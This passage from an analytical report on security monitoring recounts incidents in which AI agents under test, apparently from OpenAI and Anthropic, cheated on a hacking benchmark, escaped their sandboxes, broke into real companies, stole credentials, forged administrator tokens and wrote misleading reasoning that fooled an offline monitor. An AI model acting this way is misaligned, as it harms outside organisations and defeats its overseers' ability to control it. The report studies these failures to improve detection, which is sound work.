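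The comparison is still imperfect because the State Department had experienced staff as well as a better log, and another team might have dismissed the alerts as more false alarms. Microsoft also disabled the key on 24 June, so nobody knows whether other victims would eventually have noticed the intrusions on their own.

FireEye's case shows that an access record can expose an intruder, but it is weaker evidence about why other victims failed to notice, because Mandia does not report whether they had similar alerts or whether the intruder had added phones to their accounts. At the organisation where Volexity was working, the intruder got past the second factor without leaving a record in Duo's log.

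The Drift case suggests, but doesn't prove, that better use of access records would have helped. The clues are easy to see now that Google has published the intruder's addresses and programs, but in August 2025 an analyst would have had to pick them out of the normal traffic of every connected application. A company could test this by running a simple rule, such as an alert whenever an integration lists every type of data, on a year of old logs. The rule would probably have worked if it flagged the intruder and three other events, but probably not if it flagged the intruder and 3,000 others.

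Storm-2139 is evidence for monitoring content, since the discovery began there. Access records might have revealed the stolen keys earlier, but Microsoft has not published the sign-in data needed to check. We cannot count the Mythos case as evidence for or against access records without knowing what first revealed the group.

### Intruders who leave ordinary records

Published reports of intrusions, like AI providers' reports of misuse, cover only those that someone detected, so these five cases cannot show how often access records reveal an intruder. Suppose that 100 companies each have an intruder. In 30 of them, the intruder adds a new device, and 20 of those companies notice it. In the other 70, the intruder behaves like the account's owner, and only two companies notice. If all 22 companies publish reports, about 91% of the reports will describe an intruder detected through a new device,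 even though device records revealed only 20% of all the intruders.

FireEye also had a reason to publicise its case. It sells security services, and uncovering a major spying campaign by following up a minor alert is less embarrassing than hearing about it from a customer. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report is less affected by self-interest because Microsoft did not write it, and much of it concerns what Microsoft missed.

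Storm-0558 sometimes worked through servers near its victims, probably to blend in with legitimate traffic, so a rule based on location might have missed it. The State Department's rule worked because the way the group read email didn't match the usual pattern of applications. CISA's finding means the intruder had to leave an entry in the log, but an entry that matched the usual pattern would not have triggered the rule.

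Storm-0558 had already exploited a trusted device in 2021. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks and given one of that company's engineers access to the corporate network, without detecting that the group had compromised the engineer's laptop. The group captured a token, used it to sign in as the engineer, and had access between April and August. A rule that flagged unfamiliar devices would probably not have flagged the laptop, because Microsoft had let it connect.

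## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and Anthropic's review of its own tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on the test, and no person directed the individual steps. Both companies have published timelines of what they recorded, when their alarms went off, and what their staff did next.

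### A research environment and a live platform

OpenAI's agents were running in a research environment, where they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products: the classifiers that block dangerous requests, the standing instructions, and the second model that reviews risky actions. Hugging Face was running a live platform with customers. The incident is therefore direct evidence about monitoring in deployment at Hugging Face, but only indirect evidence about how OpenAI monitors its products.

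OpenAI's August 2026 technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in closed environments and were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers. They got out through Artifactory and also improvised a message board there to leave notes for one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers.

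Hugging Face had to detect an intruder, while OpenAI had to notice that agents it had started were exceeding their task in a test where they were assigned to attack computers.

### OpenAI's alerts from May to July

The first known warning came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI's report describes no response to this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open network services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

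The agents' heavy use of Artifactory then crashed it late on 4 July. The next day, staff responded to an alert and found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands. They concluded that the agents had administrator control. Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it, and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again by just after midnight UTC.

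| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response | Timing relative to the breach of Hugging Face on 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent on the message board and the internet | None described | 46 days before |
| 27 June | Port-sweep alert | Staff investigate and let the run continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Alert after the outage | Staff rebuild Artifactory, then resume tests | 6 days before |
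| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related calls | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym | 8 days after |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turn up in an outside account | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym completely | 9 days after |

Three of the five signals came before the breach, so OpenAI's main failure was in its response. Information also got lost between teams. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, yet OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July its existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

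If OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June and not restarted it, the July intrusion would very probably not have happened, because agents taking that test carried it out. The effect of acting in May is less certain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates the start of the research model's training to 11 June. The message board and the route to the internet were open during that training, so the model could learn to use them. Closing them in May would have prevented that. But OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew partly out of training with an official tool for collaboration between agents, so it might have appeared anyway.

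OpenAI apparently missed other early signs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts. From 13 May they used these accounts to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but saw no sign that they had found one. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report says that an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but it doesn't mention the probing.

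The alert on 19 July went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of the machine that Artifactory ran on, created another administrator account, and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Nothing in the report indicates that the agents used these credentials to interfere with monitoring, but their exposure shows why the official guidance calls for operators to protect their logs as well as keep them.

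### The shared credential and the agents' own accounts

OpenAI had deliberately given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential, so the credential could not show which agent had left a note, as with the 200 programs that shared a key in the earlier example. On 26 June, agents found a flaw that let them exchange the credential for an administrator's. Because the credential was shared, any other workload that had it could have done the same.

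OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. But according to Willison, the agents built their second message board through a part of Artifactory that required no sign-in. Anonymous requests are at least as hard to attribute as requests made with a shared credential. OpenAI could still work out later which model had done what, presumably because it had transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

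On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An inventory of accounts would have included these, but it would not have shown that they were illegitimate unless each entry named the account's owner and the person who approved it. An inventory also goes out of date quickly when software can create accounts. OpenAI's report gives exact creation times for three of the accounts. Agents created two of those nine minutes apart on the evening of 26 June, and a monthly review could have missed them for weeks.

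An alert for each new administrator account would have been faster. If a package server's staff normally add one administrator a month, the alert would raise about one false alarm a month. Someone could check it by asking the account's named owner, as FireEye did about the second phone. At OpenAI, such an alert would have gone off on 26 June, nine days before responders found an unauthorised account. The two accounts already existed when responders investigated the port sweep on 27 June.

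Neither an inventory nor an alert on new accounts would have been enough. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens and made their own administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the key material the earlier agents left behind and used it to make another administrator token, without needing a new account. As in the 2023 theft of US government email, the way to detect such tokens is to check whether the operator's own system issued them.

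### How Hugging Face detected the agents

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security signals to separate real problems from daily noise, and that several correlated signals raised the alarm. This is an example of combining weak evidence, but the disclosure doesn't report how many false alarms the system raises or how many intrusions it has missed.

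On 27 July, Hugging Face published a more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, this account describes the detection less favorably. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the system did not raise the alerts' severity as it should have, and nothing combined the signals at the time. Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late.

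The two companies' timelines together give a fairly precise measure of the delay:

| Time in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9th, 02:28 | First agent action that Hugging Face recovered, on outside systems |
| 11th, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns internal settings, including credentials |
| 11th, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 11th, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to several groups of servers |
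| 13th, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after staff cut network access |

The agents had some form of access for about 58 hours before Hugging Face shut them out. The alarm must have come earlier than that, since staff needed time to respond. The agents got from their first command to administrator access in less than seven hours, so an alarm the next morning would have been too late to stop them from getting it.

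July 11 was a Saturday, and about 44% of the recovered actions took place that day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the weekend slowed the response, although the company doesn't say so.

The number of actions also made the attack hard to follow. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed. A monitor that counted failures for each account or address would probably have caught only a small part of the total, because the agents worked from many short-lived environments and used the exposed credentials of real Hugging Face users. They also exchanged commands through ordinary public websites, including datasets on Hugging Face itself. Thousands of failures should be easy to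 notice when they are counted together, since an ordinary customer would not produce that many. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company describing its problem as correlating thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agent kept trying new routes.

After the intrusion, Hugging Face ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. Much of the evidence came from outside its own records. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its explanation that staff retrieved some of the attacking agents' logs from an outside server those agents had used as a base, then matched them with logs from Hugging Face's servers. If the attacking agents had deleted the logs on that outside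 server, the reconstruction would have been much less complete.

Even the records Hugging Face held were hard to read because the agents had compressed and scrambled the data they sent out. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the data. Other records helped investigators rule things out. For example, network traffic logs showed that the agents had not copied an internal database in bulk.

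Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis with commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked many requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

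### Linking the two investigations

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders examined files that the agents had stored in a user's account at an outside service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion into its systems. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

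Any one of these matches might have had another explanation (the credentials, for instance, could have leaked to two unrelated attackers), but it is very unlikely that all three were coincidences.

Hugging Face could see what the intruder did but not who was running it. OpenAI was running the agents and had records of their work, but nobody had yet connected those records with the news from Hugging Face. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the 19 July alert, and OpenAI states that this activity was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. If those agents had not attacked its systems, OpenAI might have taken considerably longer to learn that it was responsible for the breach.

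OpenAI's first public account, posted on 21 July, could easily have given readers the somewhat different impression that both companies had discovered the attack independently. OpenAI (2026) described how a model had broken into Hugging Face's servers, then added that "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." The post also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems.

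According to the August report, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on 13 July. OpenAI's alert came six days later, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI recognised its role only by comparing findings with Hugging Face. The July sentence is accurate if "this anomalous activity" means the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but it is misleading in context. The July post also left out the signals of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. However, OpenAI labelled the findings in that post preliminary and had known of its role for only a day. OpenAI also wrote the August report, although the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings.

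### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

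The environments belonged to Irregular, a company that builds such tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

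Anthropic had not noticed any of this, and neither had the two affected organisations it had managed to contact by the end of July. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, but this did not alert Anthropic.

People at OpenAI saw warning signs and did not act on them, whereas nobody at Anthropic had looked. The transcripts had been in storage for up to three months, and once Anthropic searched them, it found the incidents in about a day. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can give a reasonable estimate of how common a problem is, but it is likely to miss rare intrusions. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A company that reviewed a random 1% of those runs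 would have about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic reports in a later assessment that it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and that the agent missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs included a fourth incident, unnoticed since January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's systems.

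Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the designers of this search already knew what those four looked like.

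Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the transcripts, which reliably record what Claude wrote and did but are weaker evidence of why. In July it wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, because Claude had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. The later assessment concludes that the reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task, and that Anthropic should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about its beliefs.

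### Would existing monitors have caught the agents?

Both companies tested monitors on recordings of the incidents. OpenAI tried its "auto-review" system, which it offers to users of its coding agent. A second model checks each tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and blocks risky calls or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every tested run. A single block early in the chain might have stopped a run. But the report doesn't give the number of runs or the share of harmless actions that the reviewer flags. Recordings also can't show what an agent would have tried after being blocked.

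Anthropic published more detailed results for its three original incidents. It tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before they run, and an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed it |
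| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because its input included the model's reasoning. Claude kept writing that the environment was simulated, and the monitor's assessment relied on that claim. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. In the third incident, however, the reasoning revealed what the model was doing. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

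Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, but they would presumably have blocked legitimate runs of the same tests too. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack exercise. Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor auto mode in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much.

### Changes to monitoring

OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding agents, and paid less attention to research workloads. It is now extending this monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It is also setting a minimum standard for logging identity, network and administrative activity across its research systems, and adding decoys and sensors on individual machines.

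OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff had already confirmed that an alert was real and still let the run continue. The new rules for responding may therefore matter more than the new monitors. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, and on clearer rules about who may decide to stop a test.

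Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's later tests, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. The company has also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

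Because the incidents took place in another company's environment, Anthropic has asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow similar practices. They should verify before each evaluation that the environment is closed, check that the task can be solved, and tell the model which systems it may attack. They should also continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, using a monitor that has been given the permitted scope. Without the scope, a monitor could detect an attack on a computer, which is expected in these tests, but not whether the computer was part of the test or belonged to an outsider.

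## What surveys show about monitoring in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have large security teams and, after July 2026, a strong reason to improve their monitoring. Most organisations that use AI are not in that position. The evidence about them comes mainly from workshops and industry surveys.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and drew on three online workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers sorted the workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table apply these categories to the sales assistant.

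| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are contract summaries as accurate as before the model update? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does the assistant slow down on Monday mornings? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Do employees notice when a summary is wrong? |
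| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Is someone else using the sales employee's account? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and policies? | Does the company keep the logs it has to keep? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do customers end up with worse terms? |

The report lists only one obstacle under security, the difficulty of detecting deceptive models. It puts most of the problems that would hamper a search for an intruder in other sections. For example, it lists fragmented logging under operations. Attendees found it hard to keep logs when parts of a system run on separate machines. Rao and colleagues also cite Biswas, who argues that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of many agents at the same instant. An investigator might then be unable to tell whether an agent opened a contract before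 or after it read a planted instruction.

Attendees also complained about missing standards. One wanted a common layer for security monitoring that would work across AI providers. Another said it was unclear what should happen after a monitor detected an anomaly. OpenAI had this problem on 27 June, when its staff confirmed an alert and let the test continue.

Several attendees mentioned cost. Monitoring long agent tasks is especially expensive, and a vendor has little reason to build monitoring that customers won't pay for. Organisations also struggle to hire people who understand AI well enough to decide what to watch. One attendee warned that this shortage could produce "blind spots and overconfidence."

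Some of the reviewed papers warn that a model may behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it doesn't. This is a bigger problem for monitors that read the model's text than for sign-in logs, which a separate system writes. The reported difficulty of knowing who uses which systems, including on personal devices, affects both kinds of monitoring, because a company can't read the logs of a service it doesn't know its staff are using.

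These remarks are good evidence that the problems exist in some organisations, but they can't show how common the problems are. NIST asked attendees to name gaps, barriers and concerns, so a long list was likely. The workshops were not recorded, and the quotations come from near-verbatim notes without names. Two reviewers coded the remarks, but the report doesn't state how often they agreed. The attendance is also slightly uncertain, because the figures for the three workshops add up to 216, while an appendix gives a total of over 250.

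The list also reflects who attended. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI (they could choose more than one role), so companies like the one in the sales example were probably a minority. The workshops also took place before most of the agent incidents described earlier, so repeating them might produce a rather different list.

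### Three industry reports

Three annual reports provide figures. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) covers organisations that have had a breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, questions them, and IBM sponsors the research and analyses the results. Mandiant, which is part of Google, summarises its own investigations in the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines records from almost 100 contributors, such as investigators, police forces and insurance brokers.

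| | IBM | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 602 breached organisations | Mandiant's own investigations, over 500,000 hours of work | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries |
| Period | March 2025 to February 2026 | 2025 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
| Question | What did the breach cost, and which controls were in place? | How did the intruder get in, and who noticed? | Who attacked, how, and what did they take? |
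| Sponsor's interest | Sells security software | Sells investigations and security services | Sells security services |

All three reports are based on known incidents, so they leave out organisations that had no intrusion and those that never noticed one. They can't give an operator the base rate of intrusions, which is needed to estimate how many alerts will be correct.

### Access controls on AI systems

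IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that roughly one in five organisations in the sample had a breach of an AI model or application. Of those organisations, 92% lacked proper access controls on AI. Across the whole sample, 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full report, gives the share with an AI-related breach as 21%. With that figure it is possible to estimate the missing numbers:

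| | AI-related breach | No AI-related breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls on AI | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| No such controls reported | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

By this estimate, about 4% of organisations with access controls had an AI-related breach, compared with 32% of the others. This large gap is consistent with the controls working, but the two published percentages may come from differently worded questions. People also answered after the breach, and someone whose AI system has just leaked data is unlikely to describe its controls as proper. Organisations with good access controls may also have been more careful in other ways.

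An organisation can also have access controls, which keep people out, without access records, which show who got in, and vice versa. IBM's closest figure on visibility is for organisations that did not know how many applications they had or where these were. Their breaches cost about $201,000 (4%) more than the average of $4.99 million. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a corrected reprint of the ComplexDiscovery article, notes that IBM published 20 of the 30 cost factors it analysed and measured each in isolation.

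Program accounts are another weak point. Only 46% of organisations reported securing the identities of machines and agents in their AI workflows.

### Unapproved AI use

IBM also asked about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without the organisation's approval. The figure for security incidents involving it rose from 20% to 43% in a year. ComplexDiscovery describes this as a share of the sample, whereas Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a share of incidents. Ponemon recruits new organisations each year, so the rise doesn't show that any particular company got worse. The rise is unlikely to be due to organisations searching more, because the share that regularly audit for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%.

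Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) draws its figures from software that monitors company devices for outgoing data. It reports that 45% of employees now regularly use AI on these devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reach AI services through non-company accounts. The 45% includes approved use, but a headline point in the press release, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the increase as a tripling of "unapproved" use. If the 67% applies equally to regular users, about 30% of employees regularly use AI through a non-company account, not counting use on personal devices.

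This creates a large gap in access records. Suppose the sales employee pastes a contract into a chatbot through her private account. The AI provider records the prompt and the sign-in under her private email address. Her employer may have only a record that her laptop connected to the provider. If someone later steals her private password and reads the old conversation, the employer will have no record of it.

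Companies can narrow the gap with records they already hold. ComplexDiscovery suggests checking outgoing network traffic, browser data, sign-in logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Of these, only the expense claims might reveal a chatbot on an employee's own phone.

### Who notices intruders, and how soon

In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median time from an intruder's entry to detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The victim noticed first in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside organisation, such as the police or a business partner, noticed first in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%.

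The median time to detection therefore depends partly on when attackers choose to reveal themselves. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, the attacker was the first to tell the victim 44% of the time. A ransom note on day five counts as detection after five days, even though monitoring did not catch the intrusion. Intruders who want to stay hidden go undetected for much longer, with a median of 122 days for espionage and also 122 days for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities.

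The organisations in the sample probably also differ from the average company. One that catches an intruder within an hour may never call Mandiant, and one that never notices the intruder has no reason to call. These omissions bias the median in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

The remote IT workers are hard to detect from access records. Their employers issued their accounts and often their laptops, so a rule that flags unfamiliar devices would miss them. Detecting them takes other evidence, such as signs that someone always controls the laptop remotely.

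### Stolen credentials

Verizon reports that attackers first got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 13%. This is the first time in the report's 19 years that credential abuse has not been the most common route. The percentages cover 19,905 breaches and leave out those that began with an employee's error or misuse.

Sign-in records may matter in more than 13% of breaches, because that figure counts only the first way in. An intruder who enters through a software flaw may steal credentials afterwards, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

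Leaked passwords can also give some warning of an attack. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak had that leak within 95 days of the attack. A company that learns of a leak could revoke the credentials and watch those accounts closely for a few months. But the figure doesn't show how likely an attack is after a leak, because it covers only organisations that were later attacked, and many others may have had leaks without an attack.

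### Correlations presented as causes

In the study behind an IBM press release, organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security had average breach costs of $4 million and took 215 days to find and contain a breach. Those that used none had costs of $5.93 million and took 280 days. The press release says that companies using these tools "cut breach costs" by almost $2 million on average, but as ComplexDiscovery points out, the study doesn't control for how good the organisations' security was in general.

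A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all companies have good security and breaches that cost $4 million each, the other half have poor security and breaches that cost $6 million each, and the AI tools have no effect. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second use the tools, the average breach will cost $4.2 million for users and $5.8 million for non-users. The tools would appear to save $1.6 million per breach.

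The previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), has the same fault. It says that unapproved AI and weak governance "are driving up breach costs". American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* quotes another line from the report, that ungoverned systems "are more likely to be breached". IBM could not test this second claim, because it recruited only breached organisations and had no unbreached ones to compare them with.

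The methods section of the 2026 report contains more caveats than the publicity. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, the sample is not statistical and probably favours organisations with mature security, and the researchers extrapolated costs instead of taking them from accounts. Margins of error don't apply to such a sample. Verizon draws its charts with 95% confidence ranges, but these can't correct for breaches that its contributors never saw.

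### Analysts' workload

People have to read many monitoring alerts themselves. Workshop attendees asked how human reviewers should share this work with AI judges as services grow. Rao and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's concern that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. Axelsson's review suggested that frequent false alarms also erode operators' trust.

Mandiant's advice to treat routine malware alerts as urgent would add to security teams' work. Mandiant gives this advice because criminals who specialise in breaking in now pass their access to others very quickly. The median time before they do so fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. FireEye's experience with the second phone also supports taking minor alerts seriously.

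But suppose a company gets 300 minor alerts a day. At 12 an hour, the rate Erbacher uses, reading them takes 25 hours, which is more than three people's full working day. Mandiant also recommends a list of approved software, so that staff install fewer odd programs. If that removed 80% of the minor alerts, the remaining 60 would take five hours. No analyst can read an alert and respond within 22 seconds, so a company that wants to stop the hand-off must isolate the machine automatically and accept that it will sometimes cut off an innocent employee.

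Half of the organisations in IBM's sample had deployed AI agents to hunt for, respond to and contain threats. The survey doesn't show how well the agents do this. In Canale's simulation, language models without fixed rules dismissed many real attacks along with the false alarms, so relying on them alone to review alerts would be risky.

### The privacy objection

Better monitoring usually means storing more information about people. Rao and colleagues list this as a separate barrier and quote an attendee who found it hard to make a system transparent without invading users' privacy. They also cite Bluemke and colleagues, who expect AI systems to handle more private information as they spread into uses such as therapy. Workplace assistants can receive private information too. For example, an employee might paste in a doctor's letter to get help with a sick leave request.

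Access records are less intimate, but they show when and where a person works and what they read. A manager could use them to count someone's breaks or see who has been reading the grievance policy. Removing names only partly protects privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from Chan and colleagues that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user.

Storing this material also creates risks for the company. ComplexDiscovery notes that prompts, answers and agents' logs can count as evidence in a lawsuit, so the company may have to preserve them and hand them over. Rao and colleagues, citing Pratt and Tanjaya, add that the law may forbid sharing logs that contain personal data unless people consent. That could stop an AI provider and its customer from combining their records after an intrusion.

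Someone could also steal the logs. Verizon found that source code was the most common type of data that employees submitted to outside AI models. A complete log of prompts would therefore contain a second copy of some of a company's most valuable files, possibly with weaker protection than the originals. Stored text can be very useful to a thief. In the Drift case, the support cases copied from Cloudflare contained customers' access tokens. At OpenAI, agents read credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

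Heavy monitoring might even reduce what a company can see, because some employees may switch to private accounts if they know the company reads everything they type into the approved assistant. The surveys didn't test this, but it is a reasonable worry because so many people already use outside accounts.

None of this justifies keeping no records, because the victims of an intrusion have privacy interests too. Someone who steals the sales employee's password can read her customers' data, and without logs the company can't tell those customers what the intruder took. Mandiant warns that organisations without logs may have to assume, and announce, that everything was stolen. Organisations still have to decide which records to keep, how long to keep them, and who may read them.

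### What privacy safeguards cost in detection

The simplest safeguard is to delete records early, because a thief who steals 30 days of prompts gets far less than one who steals a year's worth. But the longer an intruder goes unnoticed, the more evidence of the intrusion early deletion removes. Mandiant found that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep logs for 90 days. The table shows how much of an intrusion the logs would still cover on the day of discovery.

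| Logs kept for | 14-day intrusion | 122-day intrusion | 393-day intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | All | 25% | 8% |
| 90 days | All | 74% | 23% |
| Six months, the EU AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems | All | All | 47% |
| 400 days | All | All | All |

The missing logs are always the earliest ones, which would show how the intruder got in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) therefore advises companies to keep logs well beyond 90 days and send them to central storage. Storing the logs together makes them a better target for thieves, so central storage needs stronger protection than the scattered logs did.

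A company can compromise by keeping different records for different periods, for example text for 30 days and access records for 400. After a 122-day intrusion with a stolen password, investigators could still list every document the account opened, though they could read only the last month's prompts. The compromise works less well for prompt injection, where the access records look normal and the evidence is in the text. The compromise also requires thorough deletion. ComplexDiscovery warns that retention schedules often overlook the searchable copies of documents that AI systems make, so a passage can survive after the company deletes the original.

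Under restricted review, software scans everything, but people may open a conversation only after an alert and with someone's approval. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* recommends limiting access to stored inputs that contain personal data, and telling users when a system logs or reuses their data. Approval takes time, which matters when an agent is about to send an email. More seriously, the company can no longer check what its detectors miss, because that requires reading conversations that raised no alert. It could make an exception for a small random sample, such as 1,000 of 100,000 daily sessions, which would expose 1% of them to a reviewer.

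Aggregation, the approach behind Clio, shows analysts totals instead of individual activity. It is useful for studying how people use a system, but it can hide a single intruder, much as a shared credential does. A jump in one person's document count that would be obvious on its own can disappear in the total for a department of 50.

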